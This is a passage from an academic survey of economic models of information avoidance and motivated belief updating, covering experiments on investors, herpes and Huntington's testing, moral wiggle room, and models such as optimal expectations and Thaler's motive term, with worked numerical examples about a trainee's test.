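Eliaz and Spiegler discuss three ways to give the agent more freedom, two of which keep Bayes' rule. One is to drop expected utility and let her weigh possible beliefs in some other way, much as Buchak's theory does with outcomes. They doubt that anyone could justify a particular way of weighing them. Theorists usually defend such a rule by weakening an axiom about how people choose between gambles. But this agent chooses between signals. Bayes' rule turns signals into gambles over beliefs in a non-linear way, so an axiom that sounds reasonable for the gambles may have no clear meaning for her choices between signals.

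The other is to let the value of a belief depend on the prior too. A trainee might feel worse at 27% if she started at 60% than if she started at 30%. A perfect test can then be worth different amounts at different priors, even after subtracting a line, so the proofs about perfect tests and biased advisers no longer work.

Eliaz and Spiegler reply that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so it isn't clear which earlier belief should count. They add that no choice between signals can show whether someone would rather reach 70% from 60% or from 80%. The modeller would have to invent these comparisons, and still wouldn't learn which belief the agent wants. These are good reasons not to infer the whole function from choices. But a fall in confidence seems to hurt people, as well as low confidence itself. Brown and Walasek made this distinction when they separated the shock of bad news from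 life afterwards. A modeller with other data, such as ratings of mood, might reasonably accept the extra freedom.

Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *Information Gaps*, offer a repair that Eliaz and Spiegler do not consider. In their theory, utility depends on a person's beliefs and on how much attention she pays to them. A lecturer who suspects her ratings are poor may hardly think about them until she opens the page. News can therefore hurt her even if she expected it, because it makes her think about something she had been ignoring.

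A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this changes. Suppose that believing she is able with probability z is worth 10z − 5 to the trainee at her usual level of attention, and that seeing a test result doubles her attention and therefore the value of her belief. If she is 60% confident, her belief is worth 1 without the test and 2 on average with it, so she looks. If she is 40% confident, her belief is worth −1 without the test and −2 on average with it, so she doesn't look. A trainee who wanted to be unable would make the opposite choice in each case.

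The direction of her wish now affects her behaviour, even though she updates by Bayes' rule and the value of her belief is linear. Not looking is no longer equivalent to seeing an uninformative result, because even an uninformative result would make her think about her ability. The earlier problem remains if she has to choose between two tests that draw equal attention, because attention then multiplies every value by the same number.

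This agent also behaves more like the hopeful patient. All tests give her the same average pleasure, so if accuracy has a small practical benefit, she will rank the perfect test first when she is confident. When she is fearful enough, she will refuse every test. But she will not prefer a less accurate test to a more accurate one.

In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2022) tested the theory in five experiments with 2,361 participants. People wanted information more when something had drawn their attention to the question, when they expected good news, and when the question was important, even if they could do nothing with the answer. Nobody can see how much attention a person is paying to a belief, so a modeller could use attention to explain almost any choice. The experimenters therefore manipulated attention themselves. According to a 2021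 draft of the paper, they did this by varying how recently they had raised the question.

The theory could also explain why the more confident truck drivers asked for more feedback, since the feedback would make them think about a belief they enjoyed.

### Repairs that give up Bayes' rule

Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to abandon Bayesian updating. They argue that economists who let people care about their beliefs should probably also let them draw biased conclusions. They illustrate the idea with an agent who treats every signal as if it were perfect. If she passes the trainee's test, she becomes certain that she is able, and if she fails, certain that she is not. Her chance of passing is 0.56, so her average belief after the test is 0.56, not 0.6.

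Since her posteriors no longer average to her prior, a straight line now affects her choice. Consider again the two trainees who have signed their contracts, one who wants to be able and one who doesn't. Each can take an easy test, which passes every able trainee and half of the others, or a hard one, which passes half of the able trainees and nobody else. The chance of passing is 0.8 on the easy test and 0.3 on the hard one. The trainee who wants to be able therefore chooses the easy test, and the other chooses the hard one. If they were Bayesian, both would choose the hard test.

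This rule also reproduces the student's ranking of advisers at every prior, since the lenient adviser is always the most likely to praise her. It helps less with the hopeful patient. If he wants to believe that he is healthy, he will always prefer a lenient test to a perfect one, so he still can't rank the perfect test first when he is confident. Eliaz and Spiegler claim only that the rule removes some of the difficulties.

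The rule is a poor model of human psychology. The trainee would find a coin toss as convincing as an examination. She would also accept a fail without question, whereas real people tend to look for reasons to doubt it. The rule shows that giving up Bayes' rule can help, but a modeller needs a more plausible replacement, and every replacement has its own drawback. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sorts existing rules by which seemingly reasonable property of Bayesian updating they give up.

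In *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, Salonia (2025) looks for choices that would reveal both what a person wants to believe and how she distorts the evidence. The agent first makes a choice that determines what options she will have later. She learns something about the world from the options she gets, and then picks one. For example, an investor decides whether to open her banking app. If she does, she learns from her balance how the market is doing, and she can invest or withdraw money. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and can do neither.

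Salonia's agent expects that, after seeing the evidence, she will be tempted to act on her favourite belief among those the evidence has not ruled out. She acts on a compromise between that belief and the Bayesian one, and resisting the temptation lowers her utility.

Suppose that the trainee can still turn the job down and would most like to be certain that she is able. If she fails the test, the job is worth −4.5 according to Bayes' rule and 10 according to her favourite belief. Let α be the weight of the favourite belief, with the Bayesian one counting as 1. She takes the job if 10α is more than 4.5, so α has to be above about 0.45. If α is 0.3, she declines, but resisting costs her 0.3 × 10 = 3. If she passes, both beliefs tell her to take the job and she has nothing to resist. Leaving aside her pride in the result, the test is part of a plan worth

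0.56 × 7.14 − 0.44 × 3 ≈ 2.7

She would get 2 without the test. But if she could commit beforehand to declining after a fail, she would get 4, so she should be willing to give up about 1.3 to make that commitment.

Salonia proves that a list of axioms describes exactly the choices such an agent can make. Those choices determine her prior, her tastes, her favourite belief and, if she faces temptation, its weight. The main test is whether people demand commitment. If they want the evidence but would also like to fix their response to it in advance, they probably expect to misuse it.

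Neth's agents, who doubt their own reactions, would also want to commit themselves, so it matters what people want to commit to. A trainee who fears overreacting to a fail would promise to take the job anyway, whereas Salonia's trainee would promise to decline it.

The test works only on people who foresee their own bias. Kunda's participants felt objective while building a case for what they wanted to believe, and they would have seen no reason to pay for commitment. If an experimenter finds no demand for commitment, it could be because people don't distort the evidence or because they don't know they do. The favourite belief is also the same after a test that is right 51% of the time as after one that is right 99% of the time. If strong evidence is harder to explain away, the modeller has to build that into the weight.

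Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gets avoidance from a different kind of agent, one that learns from reward and doesn't calculate with probabilities. It keeps an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. At each step it compares the reward it has just received, together with its new estimate, with its old estimate. The difference is the *prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than expected. Gershman's agent pursues positive prediction errors in place of reward itself. When it adds up the errors it expects over time, giving later ones less weight, the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave

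expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

An agent that overestimates its prospects faces disappointment on average and tends to avoid information that would correct the estimate, while an agent that underestimates them tends to seek information. Gershman cites evidence that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test.

A Bayesian would not behave like this, because by the average-posterior rule her expected prediction error is always zero. Gershman's agent must anticipate that its estimate is too high without lowering it. The mathematics allows this by holding the estimate fixed, or letting it change only slowly, while the agent calculates the errors. But an agent that could foresee its disappointment would normally have reason to correct its estimate immediately.

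The truck drivers are also a problem for this model. Among drivers with the same actual score, those who ranked themselves higher stood to get a worse surprise, so the model implies they should have asked for their scores less often, but they asked more often.

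## Modelling the agent that does not look

Bayes' rule has a better chance of explaining a refusal to look than other kinds of avoidance, because the person decides before she has any evidence to misread. The explanations so far differ on who should refuse. If utility is a smooth concave function of belief, such as k√p, people who are unsure have more to lose from a test than people who are nearly certain. Köszegi's agent refuses only when she already thinks well of herself. In Golman and Loewenstein's theory, news makes people think harder about a question, so those who expect bad news refuse.

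### After bad news

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave some participants an IQ test and had other participants rate each other's looks. They then ranked each participant from 1 to 10 within a group. Three times, they told each participant whether she ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of her group, then asked what she believed about her rank. At the end, she could pay to learn her exact rank or pay to avoid learning it.

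A Bayesian who thinks all ten ranks equally likely expects to rank 5.5th on average. If she hears that she ranks above the person she is compared with, her estimate should improve to 3.7, and if she hears that she ranks below, it should worsen to 7.3. Eil and Rao found that people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, and their answers became much harder to predict. In a control condition where people had no reason to care about the result, good and bad news had the same effect.

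According to Golman and colleagues, people who had done worse than they expected were also less likely to want to know their exact rank, and some would pay to avoid learning it.

Eil and Rao's result is the reverse of what Köszegi's agent does. It also conflicts with the experiment by Stahlberg and colleagues that Köszegi relied on. The attention theory predicts the result easily. A curve that is concave at low confidence and convex at high confidence does too, because the choice was between learning everything and learning nothing.

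The two halves of the experiment may also be connected. A lost comparison leaves room for excuses, since the other person might have been the best in the group, but an exact rank does not. Someone who has explained away three lost comparisons therefore has a reason to avoid learning her exact rank that a Bayesian would not have.

Investors behave similarly with their own money. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, found that logins to online accounts fell by 9.5% after the market declined. Their data cover 2007 and 2008, and they found the same pattern with daily, weekly and monthly returns. The effect is modest, since most investors who would have logged in after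 a rise still did so after a fall.

These investors logged in far more often than they traded, which is evidence against the explanation that they looked more often after a rise because they were thinking of selling, as a standard agent might. They also looked less when traders expected large market swings, as measured by the VIX index, even though news about their portfolios was presumably more useful then.

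Concave belief utility also has trouble explaining when investors check their accounts. The state of the market is public, so an investor who has heard that shares fell this morning already knows roughly what her account will show. Weekend logins are a clearer case, because the market is closed and a second login gives no new information. Golman and colleagues point out that investors were still more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market was up. A signal that can't change beliefs has zero value to a Bayesian whose utility depends only on her beliefs, whatever the shape of her utility function.

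These investors seem to enjoy looking at good news as well as having it. In Karlsson and colleagues' model, paying attention to a gain or loss increases its psychological impact. It also makes the investor adjust faster to her new level of wealth, which becomes her standard for judging later gains and losses. If she has a vague idea that she has lost money, she can keep using last month's wealth as her standard for a while by not checking.

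### Refusing medical tests

Offer and colleagues pooled medical studies and found more information avoidance for incurable brain diseases than for diabetes. Every model in which beliefs have their own value can produce this difference, because a treatment makes finding out useful even when the dread is the same. The difference is therefore little help in choosing between these models.

The herpes study comes closer to isolating dread. WGBH's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014) describes how Ganguly and Tasoff dealt with alternative explanations. Everyone had to give blood, so nobody could decline the test to avoid the needle. If a student declined, the staff poured 10 cc of her blood down the sink in front of her. The test results were confidential.

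In *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016), the familiar figures of 5% for type 1 and 16% for the more feared type 2 come from the half of the sample who did this experiment before another one. The online appendix also gives results for all 194 participants.

| | Gave up $10 to avoid the result | Gave up $10 to get the result |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Type 2 | 11.9% | 25.3% |

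The more feared disease still produces about twice as much avoidance, not three times as much. More people paid to know than to avoid knowing.

An agent with a concave curve can fit this, but only if she dreads type 2 much more than type 1. On average, participants thought they had a 34% chance of having type 1 and a 10% chance of having type 2. If a typical participant gets utility k√p from believing she is healthy with probability p, a perfect test lowers her expected utility by 0.15k for type 1 but only 0.05k for type 2, because she is already fairly sure she doesn't have type 2. For her to find the type 2 test more unpleasant, k must be more than three times as large for type 2 as for type 1. This is possible, since 93% of participants considered type 2 the worse disease.

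The attention theory fits these people less well than it fit the investors. If people refuse the test because they expect bad news, those who thought they were probably infected should have paid most often to avoid it. They were, if anything, less likely to pay, but so few people avoided the test that this is weak evidence.

The avoiders also gave mixed explanations. Of the 25 people who had paid to avoid a test, 15 said in the exit survey that they would like to know whether they had herpes. Perhaps they wanted to know but not that day, or had misunderstood the choice. Of the ten who said they would rather not know, nine mentioned stress or anxiety, five worried that others would find out, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anybody, which is a fear about their character rather than their health.

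In the study's lottery experiment, hope had the opposite effect from dread. Participants could open an envelope now or later to see whether they had won, and knowing early was of no use to them. When the prize was $10, 18% gave up 50 cents to find out immediately, and when it was $100, 43% did. These results suggest that people want information more when they have something good to look forward to. *Fantasy and Dread* also describes a third experiment, on made-up diseases, in which participants did not on average put off testing for longer when the disease was more severe, although some did. Participants rated their fear of the two diseases at 4.4 and 6.1 out of 7, but about 15% would have avoided testing altogether for each.

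The most detailed evidence on a real disease is about Huntington's. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, everyone who carries it eventually falls ill, and the test is perfectly predictive. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study that followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. None had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, they answered questions and a neurologist examined them for signs of the disease.

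Only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% took it before they had any symptoms. Laboratory fees were $200 to $300, which seems small compared with what is at stake in decisions about children and retirement. People who showed more signs of the disease were more likely to take the test, and worsening symptoms often prompted it. Growing older without symptoms lowers a person's risk, but it did not make people more willing to take the test.

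Köszegi's threshold would lead people to test more as the news gets worse. A person who still thinks she is probably healthy could lose that belief by taking a test, but once symptoms have ended it, she has nothing left to protect. In a second dataset, 75% of people who noticed symptoms without having been tested went on to have a test that mostly confirmed what they knew. The attention theory could explain this if such people already think about the disease all the time, so that a result would not add much. Both explanations assume that people know how likely they are to be ill, and many of these people did not. Among those with signs that left the neurologist at least 99% confident, the average person put her chance of carrying the gene at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it.

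Some of this optimism may have an innocent explanation. The examiners did not tell participants what they had found, and a patient can miss a sign that a neurologist sees. The published comparison with actual risk also contained an error. On the corrected figures, people with few symptoms judge their risk about right, and only those with more advanced symptoms are too optimistic. But their average estimate of 52% is barely above the 50% risk they were born with, and I find it hard to see how a person with unmistakable symptoms could reach that estimate by Bayes' rule.

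People who didn't know whether they carried the gene acted as optimistically as they talked. They were as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't carry it, and less than half as likely as people who knew they did. Even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%, they made the same choices about pregnancy, divorce, money and recreation as people who knew they didn't carry the gene, though a few more of them retired.

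A utility function over correct beliefs cannot produce this behaviour. An agent with ego utility or dread may refuse the test, but she then plans for the risk she actually faces. Oster and colleagues therefore use a model of "optimal expectations", in which an untested person can choose what to believe but must act on that belief, and taking the test removes the choice. In that model, she refuses the test because she intends to believe something other than what her existing evidence supports.

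### Choosing evidence that is easier to misread

People can also avoid evidence partially, by choosing a version of it that they expect to find less unpleasant. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, ran an experiment on this with 445 people at Warwick University. Everyone took an IQ test. Some then received three rounds of feedback on whether they had scored in the top half of their session. The others received feedback on whether a random number they had drawn was in the top half of a small set. After each round, participants could win £6, and more accurate beliefs gave them a better chance of winning.

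Participants received feedback as coloured balls drawn from an urn. A green ball was labelled "You are in the top half", a red one "You are in the bottom half", and a grey one only with three dots. The mix of balls in the urn depended on which half the participant was actually in, and participants knew both possible mixes.

| Version | If in the top half | If in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 green, 2 red, 2 grey | 2 green, 6 red, 2 grey |
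| B | 6 green, 4 grey | 2 green, 8 grey |
| D | 3 green, 1 red, 6 grey | 1 green, 3 red, 6 grey |
| E | 6 grey, 4 red | 2 grey, 8 red |

Version B is the same as version A, except that the red balls are grey. A grey ball is still bad news, because it is twice as likely to come from the bottom-half urn, but the participant has to work that out. Somebody who wants accurate beliefs should choose A. B was chosen by 17.0% of participants when the feedback was about a random number and by 36.4% when it was about IQ.

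A Bayesian with concave belief utility might choose B because it contains less information. She might also choose D over A, and 13.5 percentage points more people did so for IQ than for the random number. But she must be indifferent between B and E. They differ only in their colours, so they lead her to the same beliefs with the same probabilities and have the same value to her whatever the shape of her belief utility. People in the random-number group split almost evenly between the two, but 74% of the IQ group preferred B, which shows good news in green and bad news in grey.

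Neither the concave curve nor Köszegi's threshold can account for that. The threshold also predicts that people who thought they were probably in the top half would be keener on vague feedback than people who thought they were probably in the bottom half, but Castagnetti and Schmacker found no such difference. They also did not find the preference for conclusive good news that Masatlioglu and colleagues found. People avoided version E, even though it also offers conclusive good news.

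The preference for vague feedback is common but need not be strong. For someone who starts at 50%, choosing B over A lowers her expected winnings from a guess made after one ball by about 2.5 pence, which many people would pay to avoid reading an unpleasant sentence.

To find out what people did with the feedback, the experimenters assigned a second set of participants to A or B at random. They estimated how strongly each group responded to good and bad signals. Applied to a person who starts at 50%, the estimates give these beliefs after one ball:

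| | After a good signal | After a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, Bayes' rule | 75% | 25% |
| Version A, random number | 72% | 30% |
| Version A, IQ | 66% | 35% |
| Version B, Bayes' rule | 75% | 33% |
| Version B, random number | 70% | 34% |
| Version B, IQ | 63% | 46% |

In the IQ group, a grey ball hardly changed people's beliefs. This is *asymmetric updating*, in which a person moves her belief further, relative to Bayes' rule, after good news than after bad. It appeared only when the feedback concerned intelligence and the bad news was grey. People in the random-number group understood grey balls, so the colour itself wasn't confusing. The groups were small, with about 55 people each, but the difference was significant in the IQ group.

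Castagnetti and Schmacker suggest that people choose feedback that they will be able to misinterpret. People may instead just dislike being told they are in the bottom half, and misinterpret the feedback later without having planned to. The choices alone don't distinguish these possibilities, but participants' written explanations sound more like the second, as they describe a gut preference for positive-looking signals. Modelling the first requires an agent who foresees her own bias, while the second requires only an agent who dislikes seeing the red ball.

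### What a refusal tells the person who refuses

So far the agent learns nothing from her own refusal to look. But a lecturer who is unsure of her own motives can learn about them from her choices, such as not opening her ratings, just as an observer would. Economists call this *self-signalling*. It should make ignorance less comfortable, because refusing to look is itself suspicious.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, 2007) reports the standard experiment on this, which tests generosity. One person chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the basic version, the $6 option gave a stranger $1 and the $5 option gave the stranger $5. About 74% took the $5. In the hidden version, chance had decided whether the stranger's payoffs were unchanged or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was best for both people. The chooser could find out at no cost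 by pressing a button, but 44% did not. When the payoffs were in fact unchanged, only a little over a third took the $5.

By Good's theorem, anyone who would give up a dollar to help the stranger should press the button, because she might be able to help without giving up anything. Someone who doesn't care about the stranger has no reason to press it or avoid it. So if people cared only about who gets what, those who shared in the basic version would have pressed the button and then shared in the hidden version. Instead, sharing seems to have fallen by about half.

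In *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele (2017) explain this with a model in which the agent uses Bayes' rule throughout. When she acts, she knows how much she cares about the stranger, but afterwards she judges herself only by what she did. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose 100 people play Dana and colleagues' game. Forty are generous and value a dollar for the stranger at 60 cents of their own. Another 40 are reluctant and value it at 10 cents, and the remaining 20 are selfish and value it at nothing. Everyone wants to believe they aren't selfish. Being sure of it is worth 80 cents to them, and believing it with probability p is worth 80p cents.

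In the basic version, sharing costs a dollar and gives the stranger four dollars more. The generous value the stranger's gain at $2.40 and share gladly. The reluctant value it at only 40 cents, but sharing also protects their self-image, which is worth another 80 cents to them, so they share too. The selfish keep the dollar because protecting their self-image is worth only 80 cents. In all, 80 people share.

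In the hidden version, suppose only generous people look. Anyone who looks and then does no harm must be generous. Of the 60 who don't look, 40 are reluctant and 20 are selfish, so a person who hasn't looked can still think it two-thirds likely that she isn't selfish, and that belief is worth 53 cents.

- If a reluctant person looks, she gains 27 cents of self-image. But half the time she finds that her interests conflict with the stranger's. Then she feels obliged to share, at a net loss of 60 cents, which is 30 cents on average. She is better off not looking.
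- If a selfish person looks, then half the time there is no conflict, and she takes the $6 and gains 27 cents of self-image. The other half of the time she takes the $6 knowing that it hurts the stranger, and loses all 53 cents. She is also better off not looking.

Now only 40 people share when there is a conflict. The reluctant avoid the risk of giving up a dollar, and refusing to look does little harm to their self-image because they can tell themselves, correctly, that they would have shared if they had known. People's beliefs about themselves are also correct on average. The 40 who looked are certain that they aren't selfish and the 60 who didn't are two-thirds sure, which averages to 80%, the actual proportion who aren't selfish. Ignorance improves the selfish people's opinion of themselves and worsens the reluctant people's.

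Not looking works as an excuse only while enough decent people do it. Suppose that there are 35 reluctant people and 25 selfish ones. Then a person who doesn't look has only a 58% chance of being unselfish. A reluctant person would gain 33 cents of self-image by looking, which is more than the 30 cents she expects to lose, so she looks. Once all the reluctant people look, only selfish people refuse, and refusing proves that a person is selfish. The selfish people then also prefer to look and hope that there is no conflict, so nobody stays ignorant.

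Avoidance can also fail to get started. With the original numbers, a person who would take any refusal to look as proof that she is selfish will always look, and if everybody looks, there are no refusals to contradict that belief. The model therefore allows two different outcomes for the same population, so a modeller has to decide how the agent interprets a refusal before the model predicts anything.

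The model predicts that people who choose to find out will be more generous than people whom the experimenter tells, because the first group excludes those who would rather not know. Grossman and van der Weele tested this in experiments, along with other predictions that don't follow from caring about outcomes or about other people's opinion, and the results supported the model.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% of those given the choice did not look. The option to remain ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points compared with giving people the information, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment. People who chose to look were about 7 points more altruistic than those who got the information automatically. This difference fits the model, but it would also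 appear if people who didn't care about the stranger saw no point in pressing a button.

Exley and Kessler's experiments suggest that many of the refusals are of that kind. With more than 6,000 participants, they compared the usual task with versions that removed the threat to self-image and changed as little else as possible. Most of the avoidance remained, so they attribute at most 19% to 34% of it to self-image. If the same share applied to the 40% in the pooled experiments, only about 8 to 14 people in every 100 would be staying ignorant to protect their self-image.

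People who don't bother to look may also make it easier for others to choose not to look. Take the population in which ignorance unravelled, with 40 generous, 35 reluctant and 25 selfish people, and suppose that 20 of the 100, chosen at random, never press buttons. Of the other 80, the 28 reluctant and 20 selfish people can now stay ignorant as well. That makes 68 people who don't look, of whom 43, or 63%, aren't selfish. This is just enough to make not looking worthwhile for the reluctant, because each of them can tell herself that she may not have bothered.

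*Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) had already varied how much effort it takes to stay ignorant. When people had to click to see the stranger's payoffs, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click one way or the other, 25% did, and when they had to click to avoid seeing the payoffs, 3% did. Laziness easily explains this drop, but so does self-signalling, because people who click a button to stay ignorant can hardly tell themselves they just didn't bother to look. If lazy people do provide cover for those who avoid the information on purpose, an experimenter can't measure the two groups separately and add them up, because removing the lazy people changes what the others will do.

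## Modelling the agent that bends the evidence it sees

Once the trainee has failed the test, she can no longer refuse to look at the result, but she can still give it less weight than it deserves. The simplest way to model this uses odds, meaning the probability that she is able divided by the probability that she is not. Before the test her odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. As before, Bayes' rule multiplies them by four after a pass and divides them by four after a fail. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition:

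log odds after = log odds before + β × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the number by which a Bayesian multiplies her odds, here 4 for a pass and ¼ for a fail. The weight the trainee gives the result is β, which is always 1 for a Bayesian. Suppose the trainee gives a pass its full weight but a fail only half. Half the logarithm of ¼ is the logarithm of ½, so a fail multiplies her odds by ½ instead of ¼, which brings them to 0.75. She then puts her chance of being able at 0.43, when it should be 0.27.

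Weighted by the chances of passing and failing, her average posterior is

0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.429 ≈ 0.67

but her prior is 0.60. This is exactly where she breaks the average-posterior rule, and the whole excess comes from the 44% of cases in which she fails and ends up 0.16 too confident.

If she passes the test once and fails it once, the results should cancel and leave her at 60%, but she ends at 75%. She can still learn that she is not able if she keeps taking the test, because the fails eventually outweigh the passes, though her log odds fall on average only a third as fast as a Bayesian's. The bias doesn't change her decision after a single fail, since at 43% she still declines the job. She would take it after a fail only if she gave the fail less than about 29% of its proper weight.

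Discounting also affects whether she wants to take the test. When her pride was k√p and she updated correctly, the test lowered her average pride from 0.775k to 0.748k. If she halves the weight of a fail, the test raises it to 0.807k. Someone who expects to explain away bad news has less reason to avoid it, so a modeller who gives one agent both defences should expect her to use each less.

A critic could reply that she follows Bayes' rule but has an unusual opinion of the test. If she thought that able candidates pass four times in seven and the others once in seven, Bayes' rule would give her the same two posteriors. She would expect to pass only 40% of the time and to have an average posterior of 0.6. In fact, 56% of trainees like her pass. Her beliefs therefore violate Bayes' rule only if she knows how accurate the test is, so experimenters have to tell participants exactly how reliable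 their feedback is.

### Optimal expectations

Nothing so far explains why she gives a fail half its weight rather than a tenth. The harm from bad decisions could limit how far she discounts it, as in the theory of *optimal expectations*, in which an agent holds the beliefs that give her the highest combined value from the pleasure of believing them and the results of acting on them. The economists Brunnermeier and Parker published the theory in 2005, and Oster and colleagues applied it to Huntington's disease.

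Suppose that the trainee has failed and can choose her belief. If she believes with probability b that she is able, her pride is worth kb. With any belief up to 50%, she declines the job, which is worth 0, so the best of these beliefs is 50%, where her pride is highest. With any belief above 50%, she takes the job and loses 4.5 on average, so the best of these is certainty. A belief of 50% is worth 0.5k and certainty is worth k − 4.5, so she chooses certainty if k is above about 9 and 50% if it is lower, and she never chooses 43%.

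She jumps like this because she faces a single decision with a known threshold. If she doesn't know what decisions are coming, even a small distortion might lead her into a mistake. Say that somebody will offer her an opportunity worth taking only if her chance of being able is above some level, and that every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If p is the Bayesian probability and S measures how much is at stake, her total is

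kb + S(pb − b²/2)

which is highest at b = p + k/S. She now reaches 43% after a fail if k is about 16% of S.

*Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) builds the same trade-off into a model of updating. The agent chooses a starting belief and how informative to consider good and bad results. She then applies Bayes' rule with those values, rather than choosing her belief after each result. If she expects a long series of results, she does best to give both kinds too little weight, and to give bad results less weight than good ones.

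On a test like the trainee's, a pass should eventually count four times as much as a fail. A trainee who is not able fails four times for every pass, so with these weights her confidence doesn't tend to fall. An able trainee still becomes almost certain that she is able. The agent underweights good news too, because large swings in confidence would sometimes lead a trainee who is not able to take a job she can't do.

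The model also predicts that people with little confidence will pay to avoid a definitive answer, even when their pride is proportional to their confidence, because the answer would destroy a belief they have carefully maintained. This holds only if the agent decides at the start how she will treat such answers, while she still knows how accurate the results are. Mobius and colleagues show that if she decides later, trusting her own distorted figures, she values the answer much as an ordinary Bayesian would, because she doesn't know that she has anything to fear from it.

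### Distortion at a cost

A modeller can also assume that distortion takes mental effort. Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, give their agent the total

kb + ½M(1 + 2pb − b²) − c(b − p)²

The first term is her pride. The second is what she expects to win from an experimenter who offers a prize of M for accurate beliefs, and the third is the effort of believing something other than the Bayesian answer. Her best belief is

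b = p + k/(M + 2c)

With no mental effort, this is the formula for optimal expectations again, with M in place of S.

The shift is the same size after good news as after bad. If it takes the trainee from 27% to 43% after a fail, it would take her from 86% to just over 100% after a pass, so she would stop at certainty. The penalty for going from 84% to 100% is also no larger than for going from 27% to 43%, although certainty should be much harder to justify.

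Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Their agent maximises

value of the belief + α × (how well it fits the evidence) − λ × (distance from her prior)

If being sure that she is able is worth u to the trainee, and weaker beliefs are worth proportionally less, her best belief satisfies

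log odds after = log odds before + (α/λ) × log(likelihood ratio) + u/λ

She never reaches certainty, because a finite wish adds only a finite amount to her log odds. The model penalises her for moving away from her prior, whereas Drobner and Goerg's model penalises moving away from the Bayesian answer. This lets a modeller describe someone who is stubborn but not vain, because she underreacts to good and bad news alike if u is zero and α is less than λ. If α equals λ, the evidence gets its full weight and the two penalties are equivalent.

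So far the model's results come only from simulations. In one, two agents with the same prior and the same evidence but opposite wishes ended up disagreeing, and they disagreed less when α or λ was high. In another, an agent with a strong enough aversion to changing her mind preferred mild evidence against what she wished were true over strong evidence for it.

### A wish that works like evidence

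The third approach does without any calculation of costs. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, multiplies the usual two ingredients of Bayes' rule by a third:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood × motive^φ

The motive term is larger for states the person would rather believe in, and φ is her susceptibility. If φ is zero, she is a Bayesian. Otherwise she acts as if she had received an extra signal in favour of what she wants to believe. Her wish adds a constant to the log odds, as it does for Hyland and Albarracin's agent when α equals λ. But Thaler's agent doesn't weigh anything up, and she gets no benefit from her bias.

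Suppose the trainee's wish doubles her odds. A fail still takes her to 43%, but a pass takes her to 92%, whereas the half-weight rule leaves her at the correct 86%. With the doubled odds, her average posterior is 71%.

A constant push is hard to tell from unequal weights. The trainee who gives a pass full weight and a fail half weight has the same beliefs as one who gives every result three-quarters of its weight and multiplies her odds by 1.41 after each one. As long as good and bad results are equally strong and their strength never changes, no data on beliefs can distinguish the two.

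The two rules predict different beliefs when the test is uninformative. If everyone passes with probability one half, a trainee with unequal weights stays at 60%, because the result contains no evidence to weight, but a trainee whose wish doubles her odds goes to 75%. Thaler relies on this difference in his experiments on trust in news sources, in which a Bayesian would have nothing to learn. Doubling the odds also creates a problem for the modeller, because after three uninformative tests this trainee would be 92% sure of herself. The modeller has to decide whether the wish changes her odds once or every time news arrives.

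### Adopting the more valuable belief

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) also has no penalty for distance. The agent first works out the Bayesian posterior unconsciously. She then adopts whichever conclusion has the higher expected value, as Pascal recommended for belief in God, and experiences it as true.

Say that after a fail, believing that she is able is worth 10 to the trainee if she is right and 3 if she is wrong, and believing that she is not able is worth 5 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The two beliefs have expected values of

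0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 3 ≈ 4.9 (able)

0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 0 ≈ 3.6 (not able)

so she believes that she is able. If being right became worth 5 more in both cases, the values would be about 6.3 and 7.3, and she would accept that she is not.

The state this agent hopes for does not affect what she believes. If being able would make her life better, it would do so whatever she believed, so it adds the same amount to the value of each belief. Only the consequences of believing matter, so she will be too pessimistic if false reassurance is dangerous. Rigoli cites a study by Harris and colleagues in which participants judged how likely a child was to eat a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher probabilities when the child's father could still put up a fence in response to their judgment.

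The theory has two weaknesses as a model of how someone updates. First, the agent's confidence is the difference between two values, about 1.3 in this example, and not a probability, so the average-posterior rule doesn't apply to it. Second, the evidence may have too little influence. Rigoli imagines a person who will receive a billion dollars if she believes that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States, and argues that she won't believe it because the value of money has an upper limit. But if she gets the money whether or not the belief is true, the evidence still doesn't change how much the money counts in favour of believing. She will resist only if being right is worth about as much to her as the money.

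### When mistakes become more expensive

The models differ in what they predict if the trainee has more to lose from a mistake.

| Model | Effect of more expensive mistakes |
|---|---|
| Optimal expectations | The distortion shrinks towards zero |
| Drobner and Goerg | The distortion shrinks towards zero |
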